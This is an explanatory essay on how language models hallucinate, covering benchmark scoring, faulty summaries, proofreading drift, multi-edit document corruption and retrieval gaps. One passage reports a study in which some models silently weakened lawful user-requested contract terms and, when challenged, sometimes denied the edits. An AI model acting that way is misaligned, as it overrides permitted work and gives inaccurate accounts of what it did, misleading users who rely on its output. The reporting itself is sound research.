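At least one prominent benchmark, AA-Omniscience, now penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, launched it in November 2025. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

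Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per hundred questions, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a confidence threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

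The denominator excludes right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one.

People can easily mistake this rate for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and a net score of 20, so it must have given about 37 wrong answers per hundred questions (57 − 37 = 20). It didn't get 43 questions right, and 37 out of 43 is a hallucination rate of 86%. But it gave about 94 full answers per hundred questions, and about 39% of those were wrong.

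GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but ranked third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked GPT-5.5, even though the other two had a better balance of right and wrong answers.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If GPT-5.5 had correctly answered the six questions per hundred that it skipped or only partly answered, it would have had 63 right and 37 wrong. Its rate would have risen from 86% to 100% without any more false statements. A very low rate can be just as uninformative, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. In Artificial Analysis' standings from later in 2026, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

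### Bolder and more cautious models

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when AA-Omniscience came out, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 67.2% accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the highest so far, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score was unchanged.

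Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong ones. On balance, about half the extra answers were right, which fits the 50% threshold at which a penalty of 1 makes answering and abstaining equally good.

Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%.

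Version 1.1, from October 2026, has half as many questions as the original. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new set, so the results can't be compared with those above.

On 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new questions, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a hallucination rate of 11% and the best net score, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 came second on net score with 48, and Fable 5.1 came third with 46.

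Argon gave few wrong answers (4%), but it must also have got fewer than half of the questions right. With so few wrong answers, getting half right would have put it in the top three on net score.

The published figures are enough to estimate how Fable 5.1 and Carbon would compare under other penalties. The numbers are rounded and given per hundred questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
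|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 is better for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, perhaps because they will check each one anyway. The two models score equally at a penalty of about 0.5, so Carbon is better for anyone who minds a wrong answer more than half as much as they value a right one. This calculation assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if told the penalty, but the SimpleQA experiment suggests that this is not quite true.

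Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models on overall ability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a widely read leaderboard now gives some credit for abstaining. But under this formula, a model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. If Fable 5.1 turned one of its ten partial answers or abstentions into a right answer, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy and lose 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise. Subtracting wrong answers directly, as the net score does, avoids this.

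### How much abstention would people accept?

People want answers, so a chatbot that often says it doesn't know may lose users to one that always answers, even if that one is often wrong. GPT-5 mini declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions, which would be frustrating in daily use.

Tests like AA-Omniscience are much harder than the questions people normally ask, most of which concern better-known facts. A model that declines a third of AA-Omniscience's questions may therefore decline very few everyday ones, though the benchmark results can't show how few.

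Caution also often loses few right answers compared with the number of wrong ones it prevents. In the SimpleQA experiment, checking whether two answers agreed removed about 7 of GPT-5's right answers per hundred questions and prevented about 30 wrong ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 10 and prevented 19, which is worthwhile for anyone who minds a wrong answer at least about half as much as they value a right one. The method also costs more money, because the model has to write two answers and then compare them.

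A chatbot can also say less without refusing to answer. If it has some idea of when Kalai was born, it could say "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. It could also say that it is unsure, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. Binary grading usually gives no credit for any of these responses, and neither does grading with only the categories right, wrong and abstained. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately simplified by using those three categories.

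They also acknowledge that open rubrics have a weakness, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could learn to behave well when the prompt states a penalty and still guess when it doesn't. Tests without a stated rule are closer to normal use in this respect. A company could put a confidence threshold in its chatbot's standing instructions, so that a legal assistant would be more cautious than a quiz game. However, the experiment did not test whether this works outside short factual questions.

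### Confidence in a long answer

The threshold rule is simple to apply to a reply that contains one fact, but much harder to apply to a biography or a report. Suppose a model writes a biography with 30 statements, is 99% sure of each, and the errors are independent. By the earlier formula for errors per reply, the whole biography has only about a 74% chance of being correct. Under a 90% threshold, the model should refuse to write it, even though it is almost certain of every sentence.

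The natural solution is to apply the confidence threshold to each statement, so that the model keeps the statements that meet it and drops or qualifies the rest. Kalai and colleagues count a reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, but they accept that it would make sense to consider how many it contains. But to score by statement, someone has to divide the reply into statements, decide which ones matter and prevent the model from earning points by adding safe, trivial ones.

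Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem either. It can produce sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". Humanity's Last Exam collects stated confidence and compares it with the model's accuracy, but that doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would still be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues prefer to look at what the model does. Researchers can ask the same questions under several stated penalties for wrong answers, then see whether the model abstains more as the penalty increases and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough to justify the risk. This method doesn't require a confidence figure, and it works however the model words its answers. They tried it only on SimpleQA, though, where every answer is a single short fact.

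### Are the tests really to blame?

The most serious doubt is whether scoring is the main cause. The SimpleQA experiment shows that a developer who judged methods by accuracy would reject a useful one. It doesn't show that any developer has done so, or that a model would hallucinate less if its developer had used different tests. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one loses points for wrong answers.

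Models may also guess because they can't detect which facts they lack. In Anthropic's experiments, a familiar name switched off the default refusal even when the model lacked the fact, and changing a leaderboard alone would not fix that. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are further evidence, since the models kept guessing even though the prompt stated the penalty.

Defenders of the incentive argument can reply that these models came out of years of development in which accuracy decided which version was better. A model selected for guessing might well keep guessing when a prompt asks for caution. Kalai and colleagues also claim less in the blog post than critics might assume. They say that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. They add that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline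 a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

Scoring probably does push models towards guessing, but the differences between current models suggest that developers can make a chatbot more cautious without waiting for the leaderboards to change. Companies face the same public leaderboards, yet on the same questions Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 69%. GPT-5 mini was already abstaining on half of SimpleQA when almost every major benchmark counted that against it. Blaming the tests is also convenient for a developer, and most of Kalai's team worked at OpenAI.

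## Where does rewriting and summarising supplied text go wrong?

A chatbot has much less need to guess when the user supplies the text, but it can still misreport it. When Vectara tested leading models in late 2025, several made errors in more than a tenth of their summaries. These error rates don't distinguish invented facts from smaller errors, such as leaving out a "may".

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of ways to detect hallucinations, includes instructions for writing finance texts that are likely to trip up a summariser. One sample sentence reports a 12% rise in the use of digital advisory tools, but only among retail clients in one region and one quarter. A longer, made-up version of the sentence can illustrate five common errors:

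> Preliminary figures suggest that use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in Asia-Pacific in the third quarter of 2025, while complaints about the tools doubled.

| Error | What a faulty summary might do |
|---|---|
| Added detail | Credit younger clients with the increase |
| Altered number or name | Give the increase as 21% |
| Lost qualification | State the 12% as a fact, without "preliminary figures suggest" |
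| Omission | Leave out the complaints |
| Broader claim | Report a 12% rise with no region or period, as if it applied to all clients |

A reader can catch an altered number by searching for it in the original. Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the summary points to them, so the reader has to check the whole original against the summary. Tests such as *HALOGEN*, which check only what a summary includes, also miss omissions.

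### Which additions count as errors?

People disagree about some of these errors, which is one reason published rates differ. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, to mark every doubtful phrase in 660 summaries. Ten models had each summarised the same 66 passages.

The annotators had three labels for a doubtful phrase. An unwanted hallucination contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true. A benign one also departs from the passage, but readers would accept it because general knowledge or common sense supports it. A questionable one is a phrase that people might disagree about calling a hallucination. An older model added the correct year, 2016, to a summary about a London mayoral contest. Maynez and colleagues counted this as a hallucination, but it would be benign by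 these definitions.

The table shows how the share of faulty summaries changes as the definition widens.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 70% | 80% |

GPT-4o does better than GPT-3.5 Turbo if benign additions are acceptable, but worse if they count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better than the small Llama model on the first two measures but worse on the third, because the worst fault in 21% of Claude's summaries was a benign addition.

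Bao and colleagues measured how well the annotators agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.75 for the clear cases, where summaries were either faithful or had an unwanted hallucination. It fell to 0.58 when the team treated questionable summaries as a separate group and counted benign ones as faithful. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

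The error rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary summaries, because the team chose passages for which automatic detectors had disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. The models also date from 2024. The best detector averaged 58% accuracy across faithful and unfaithful summaries, where guessing would give 50%. The selection partly explains this low score, since some detectors must be wrong whenever they disagree.

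### Summaries that claim more than the research

Scientific papers usually limit their conclusions to the people studied, and a summary can remove those limits without inventing any facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals.

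The researchers looked for three kinds of change in the summaries. A summary could turn a result about a specific group into a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". It could move a result from the past tense to the present. It could also turn a finding into advice, for example by changing "patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from a therapy" into a recommendation to use the therapy. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* notes that the differences were often subtle. Changing "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective" alters only one word, but it implies that the treatment will work for future patients.

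The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained at least one such broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Three of the four models wrote worse summaries when asked to be accurate. The effect on DeepSeek was very large, and the reason is unclear. A user who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore get a less faithful summary and trust it more.

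Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 600 summaries of the full articles, from three models, with summaries that experts had written for a medical newsletter. The experts' summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', but the ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' would have, which is less than three times the share.

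The newer models in the study did worse overall than the older ones, but not consistently. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 broad summaries from the medical abstracts, well below ChatGPT-4o's 65, and none of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. Setting the randomness of the output to its lowest level cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, although people using a chatbot's website usually can't change that setting.

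The study counts a change of tense as an overgeneralisation, even though many readers would find some of those changes harmless. It also compares summaries only with the original text, without assessing whether the broader claims were justified. This is the right test of faithfulness, but it doesn't measure how often the summaries were false.

A summary can be wrong because the supplied text is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes a study of 194,631 articles based on cross-sectional data, which record many people or places at one time and rarely show what caused what. On average, 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract. A faithful summary of such an article repeats the overclaim. The researchers also had five models summarise 100 articles each, and some summaries dropped hedges or introduced causal claims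 where the article had described only an association.

### Several documents at once

To summarise several documents, a model must decide which points belong together and report each one correctly. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations, each about 750 words long, and asked for bullet points on one subtopic. They counted a bullet as a hallucination if it matched nothing on an existing list of the points the documents made on that subtopic.

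By this measure, the models' average hallucination rates ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. The rates barely changed as the number of documents grew, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose rate rose by up to 10 percentage points. However, with more documents, the summaries covered a smaller share of the points on the list. Errors were also more common towards the end of a summary.

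Belem and colleagues read more than 700 of the bullets themselves and found that most errors were bullets that were off the subtopic, repeated another bullet or were too general to be useful. A bullet that accurately reported a different part of the conversation would still count as a hallucination, so the three-quarters figure for conversations does not mean that models invented that much of what they wrote. The rates for conversations also changed by about 30 percentage points depending on how the team treated partial matches, and the published figures use the more generous rule.

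The team then asked for only the points that more than one document made, as someone might to avoid relying on a single source. The summaries got shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Simple clean-up methods, such as having a model filter the bullets afterwards, lowered the rate by at most 7 percentage points and also removed some correct bullets.

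All five models are from 2024, and a language model did the grading, so the results are better evidence that chatbots can make mistakes on this task than of how often current ones do.

### Proofreading that changes the argument

The best recent evidence suggests that chatbots can also make mistakes when proofreading, paraphrasing or formatting text. Researchers have studied these tasks far less than summarising, perhaps because they seem too simple to go wrong.

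*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their first draft after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare the models' revisions with the students' own. Their instructions to the models ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

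One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about production costs. The result is grammatical, but a reason in favour of the cars now comes just before the conclusion that the country isn't ready for them.

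To measure such changes across all the essays, the team used a program that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The models' edits moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Under that instruction, the models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' revisions typically changed the share of any type of word by less than 5%.

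These measurements don't show how many essays ended up with a different argument. Replacing "I think" with "the evidence suggests" could change the measurements without changing an essay's conclusion. The expert feedback also complicates the result because it covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model told to fix only the grammar has conflicting instructions if the feedback says the argument needs more support. But Abdulhai and colleagues also saw large shifts without the feedback, and feedback of any kind wouldn't explain a reversed comparison.

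Some models also alter content because it seems unwise or unfair. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 current models 145 lawful, clear requests for business documents, such as writing up payment terms that the user had negotiated. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or changed what the user had asked for without saying so.

Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon at 14% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12%. The 13 non-Claude models averaged 6%. In legal documents, the rate was 71% for the two Claude models and 20% for the others.

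AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns of conversation. In about three-quarters of cases, the model acknowledged that it had substituted its own judgement. In a fifth, it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

A model that softens a harsh contract term without saying so can do harm, because the user may send the other side terms that nobody agreed to. The user might have welcomed the same change as a suggestion. Better copying would not prevent silent changes, since the model may have read the terms correctly and still altered them. The Claude models that stayed closest to scientific abstracts were older ones, so a developer's good record on one kind of faithfulness is a poor guide to how its later models will treat a contract.

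### Requests that only look like rewriting

Some errors in rewritten text are errors of recall, which commonly occur when a chatbot expands a draft. In an essay from Abdulhai and colleagues' study, a student wrote that Google was researching and building self-driving cars, and that testing had begun. When asked to expand the essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash put Google "at the forefront" of the technology and added that its widespread use "presents a complex dual potential". The first addition is a factual claim that the student hadn't made, and the second is padding. Asking a chatbot to add references also risks errors of recall.

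Chatbots also invent content when a user asks about something the supplied documents don't cover. Belem and colleagues tested this with 250 requests for summaries of subtopics absent from the documents. The prompt told the models to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo still produced a summary up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining about 71% of the time. Most models declined less often as the number of documents increased.

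In the extreme case, the user asks for a summary of a paper but supplies only its title. Without the paper or a search, the model has to answer from memory, as it would a factual question, and it may never have stored the paper's contents. The words in the title are enough for it to write a convincing abstract, and the user has no text to check it against.

Sam Illingworth (2026) describes what may be such a case in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026, he asked Claude to summarise a paper that he and Kirsten Jack had published in 2018. They had run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems to learn what people thought about environmental change. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study didn't measure memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary also dated the paper to 2019.

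Illingworth doesn't say whether he attached the paper or gave Claude only its title or a link. The errors look more like failed recall than misreading, because a published paper normally has its date on the first page, where a model could copy it, and the full text would have included many pages about workshops and poems. But this is a guess, and if Claude did have the paper, the errors would be a much more serious failure of summarising.

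Illingworth writes that invented references have since almost disappeared from the replies he gets. He now more often sees summaries that overstate real sources, such as by reporting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2026 study of six models and 100 articles, which found that guardrails in the prompt can reduce this kind of overclaim. This is compatible with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy backfired, because an instruction not to turn correlations into causes gives a model something definite to follow, unlike "avoid inaccuracies".

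A user can also believe that the model has a document when it doesn't. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, says that a file upload can fail without warning and the chatbot may then write an analysis anyway. Hetzscholdt cites an OpenAI test in which o3 answered 86.7% of the time when asked about images that the testers had removed. The test used images and an older model, so the rate may be quite different for a missing report today, but the cause would be much the same. The request implies that a document exists, and a normal-looking answer fits the request better than an admission that nothing arrived.

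### Editing the same file twenty times

Even when the model has the whole text and a precise instruction, small risks can add up over a long job. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and sheet music, with five to ten editing tasks for each document.

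Checking thousands of edited files by hand would be very expensive, so the team used edits that can be undone. In one task, they asked the model to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into a file for each category of expense. A second instruction asked it to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Other tasks convert the ledger's amounts to euros and back, or the ledger itself to another accounting format and back.

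For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares the two versions. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms does not. If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{10}$ is the version after ten round trips, the final score is

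$$\text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{10})$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the comparison program's result, from 0 to 1. Each round trip has two edits, so the full test has 20. The model starts every edit in a new conversation and sees only the current files, the instruction and some related documents that it doesn't need.

The table shows percentage scores for six of the nineteen models tested. The last column shows what the final score would have been if every round trip had done as much proportional damage as the first.

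| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average, which the paper describes as corrupting a quarter of the content. The score weights some parts of a document more heavily than others, so this doesn't mean a quarter of the words were wrong.

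GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead, so a short trial would have been misleading.

The field affected the results as much as the model did. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98% for preserving Python files after 20 edits, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and highly structured files than on ordinary prose such as recipes and fiction.

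### Why the damage slows down

If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% of the score on every round trip, it would have finished with

$$0.943^{10} \approx 0.56$$

Its actual score was 0.715, so the damage didn't compound at a constant rate. The score fell by 5.7 points in the first round trip and by only 0.6 in the tenth.

One likely reason is that the average combines sturdy documents with fragile ones. Suppose that half the documents never suffer any damage and the other half keep 88.6% of their score on each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten, it is

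$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.886^{10}) \approx 0.65$$

This made-up mixture covers more than half of the gap between 0.56 and 0.715. Repetition may explain some of the rest. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the researchers reused them, and an edit can't destroy the same detail twice. Still, when the team extended the test to 100 edits for four models, all four models' scores kept falling, and GPT 5.4 dropped below 60%.

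The smooth averages also don't show that scores often fell suddenly. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had at least one. These drops accounted for more than 80% of the damage for every model. A user who checked the first few edits would often find nothing wrong, and could then lose a large part of the file in the next one.

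When weaker models made errors, they mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but got it wrong. Wrong content is harder to notice than missing content. A cook will probably see that a recipe has no butter, but may not question an incorrect amount, such as 800 grams.

The test could make models look better or worse at editing than they are in ordinary use. A model could do the first edit badly and still score highly if that edit was easy to reverse. In a check of about 12,400 edits, a language model classified roughly one in six as only partly following the instruction, which makes them easier to undo. The test also requires 20 major reorganisations of the same file with nobody checking the results, which few people would ask for. It leaves out requests such as "improve the style", because no instruction could restore the exact original. The results are therefore weak evidence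 about a single round of polishing.

### Rewriting a whole file to change one part

In the main test, the models had no editing tools, so they had to write out each changed file in full. Many chatbots also write out the whole text when a user asks for a small correction to a pasted report. Each sentence the model rewrites is another chance to change something, including sentences unrelated to the request.

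A rough calculation shows how the length of the rewritten text matters. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of miscopying any token, and that it rewrites a file of 3,000 tokens. The chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99999^{3000} \approx 3\%$$

After 20 rewrites, the model has written 60,000 tokens, and the chance of at least one error is about 45%. If the model replaced only 50 tokens per edit and ordinary software left the rest unchanged, the chance after 20 edits would be about 1%. The error rate here is invented, and real errors span more than one token, but the comparison holds for any error that can occur only in text the model rewrites.

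Length had a large effect in DELEGATE-52 too. On 1,000-token documents, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after 20. On 10,000-token documents, it scored 90.1% after two edits and 59.9% after 20. Removing the unneeded documents from the prompt raised its final score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. In principle, tools should help because a model can use them to change one line and leave the others untouched, but the models often didn't use them that way. GPT 5.4 edited by running code 45% of the time and wrote the file out 49% of the time. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits. The tools also made the models read two to five times as much text.

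The result doesn't show that targeted editing fails. The researchers left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and the hardest tasks involved splitting, merging or reclassifying a whole document. Correcting a date in a report is a different job, and a search-and-replace would leave the rest of the report unchanged.

The researchers published a clarification after the paper's title caused much discussion. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long jobs with little human checking, not a measure of how well deployed products work. It reports damage of 19% to 34% for strong models after 20 edits, but under 1% on average for Python. It adds that the experiment's basic tools don't represent commercial systems, which can reduce such errors with repeated checks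 and specialised tools.

This is a fair reading of the experiment, which tested models rather than finished products. But Microsoft sells such products, and the clarification gives no figures for how much the extra checks help.

The models in the study are also older than those in AlShikh's test. The newest GPT model, GPT 5.4, came out in March 2026 and finished with 71.5%. The version of GPT-4o in the study came out 16 months earlier and finished with 14.7%. Because models have improved so quickly, the scores probably overstate how much damage a current model would do in the same 20 edits.

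## How far do web search and attached documents fix factual answers?

A chatbot with web search can look for an answer instead of recalling it. Its software fetches pages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, which researchers call retrieval. The same method works with a private collection, such as a company's files. Retrieval helps because models are good at finding one fact in a short passage. But the software has to fetch the right passage first, and in recent tests chatbots with search still got many practical questions wrong.

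### From question to citation

When a user asks a chatbot with web search for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, the model writes either an answer or a search query. If it writes a query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model then chooses which pages to open, the software adds their text as well, and the model writes a reply with links. The model may search several times before it replies, and each step can introduce an error.

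| Step | What can go wrong | In the dissertation example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model answers from memory | It invents a title, as it did without search |
| Writing the query | The query is too vague | It finds the thesis of another academic called Kalai |
| Choosing sources | The page is wrong or out of date | It opens a page that repeats a title some chatbot invented |
| Reading | The model takes the wrong detail from a good page | It gives the title of one of Kalai's papers |
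| Answering | The model adds details from memory | It copies the title but guesses the year |
| Citing | The link doesn't support the statement | It gives the right title and links to a page that doesn't mention it |

An attached document removes the first three steps if all of it fits in the prompt. If it doesn't fit, the software may search the attachment and pass on only the passages that seem relevant. A user who attaches a 300-page contract may assume the model received all of it, when the software passed on only a few pages.

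Recent models nearly always search the web when asked about elections. Anthropic tested Claude with more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterms, such as a request for the list of candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. These figures measure only how often the models searched, so they don't establish Anthropic's conclusion that users consistently get up-to-date information. A model could still have opened an old page or misread a new one. The rate may also be lower for questions whose answers seem unlikely to have changed, such as one about a dissertation.

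### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

In the test on Mexican financial regulation, models did well when given passages that contained every fact they needed. A search may not find such a passage. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, tested what models do when the retrieved text is on the right subject but lacks the information needed to answer the question.

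They call a text $C$ sufficient for a question $Q$ if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a biography that misdates Kalai's thesis to 2002 is still sufficient for a question about the year of the thesis.

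The team used three sets of questions:

- 452 questions from FreshQA, about facts that change over time, with web pages that people had picked to support the answers
- 500 from Musique, which require combining two to four facts, with 20 short passages each
- 500 from HotPotQA, with the five passages that a search program ranked highest

Gemini 1.5 Pro classified each text as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. It was right on 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had also labelled. A language model then helped sort the replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations, with any wrong answer counted as a hallucination.

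Even though the Musique test includes a fixed set of passages, the supplied text was insufficient to answer 55.4% of the questions. Raising the limit on supplied text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made slightly more questions answerable, and raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

Joren and colleagues found that the larger models did well when the text was sufficient, though these models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. When the text was insufficient, they often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The next table shows how often they abstained with and without retrieved text.

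| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall in refusals is good, because the documents answered questions that the models had rightly declined before, and accuracy improved overall. But the models also became more likely to answer when the documents didn't help. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text on the subject makes a model more confident. A familiar name similarly weakened Claude's default refusal to answer.

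The size of the effect is uncertain. It was only about 3 percentage points for GPT-4o, and Gemini's 100% is suspicious. Gemini must have been able to answer some of the questions correctly, so the figure probably reflects how it interpreted the prompt.

Making the model decline whenever the text is insufficient would lose many right answers, because models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time in those cases. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, as on yes-or-no questions. Others combined partial information from the text with the model's memory. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not the role, which had to come from the model's memory.

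Joren and colleagues instead trained a small program to predict errors from both the model's stated confidence and the sufficiency label, and made the model abstain when the predicted risk of error was high. Among the questions that models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%, although one small model gained nothing on Musique. Training models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, since they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

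These results show why better search can't fix everything. Let $s$ be the share of questions with sufficient text, and let $w_s$ and $w_i$ be the rates of wrong answers with sufficient and insufficient text. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = s\,w_s + (1-s)\,w_i$$

As an invented example, suppose a model answers wrongly 10% of the time when it has sufficient text and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If the search finds sufficient text for 45% of questions, 26.5% of all answers are wrong. If it finds sufficient text for 90%, the share falls to 13%. A perfect search would still leave 10% wrong, and the model could reduce that only by reading better or declining to answer more often. The models in the study date from 2024. Newer chatbots can also search again if the first pages don't help, so they may lack sufficient text less often.

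### Voting questions with search turned on

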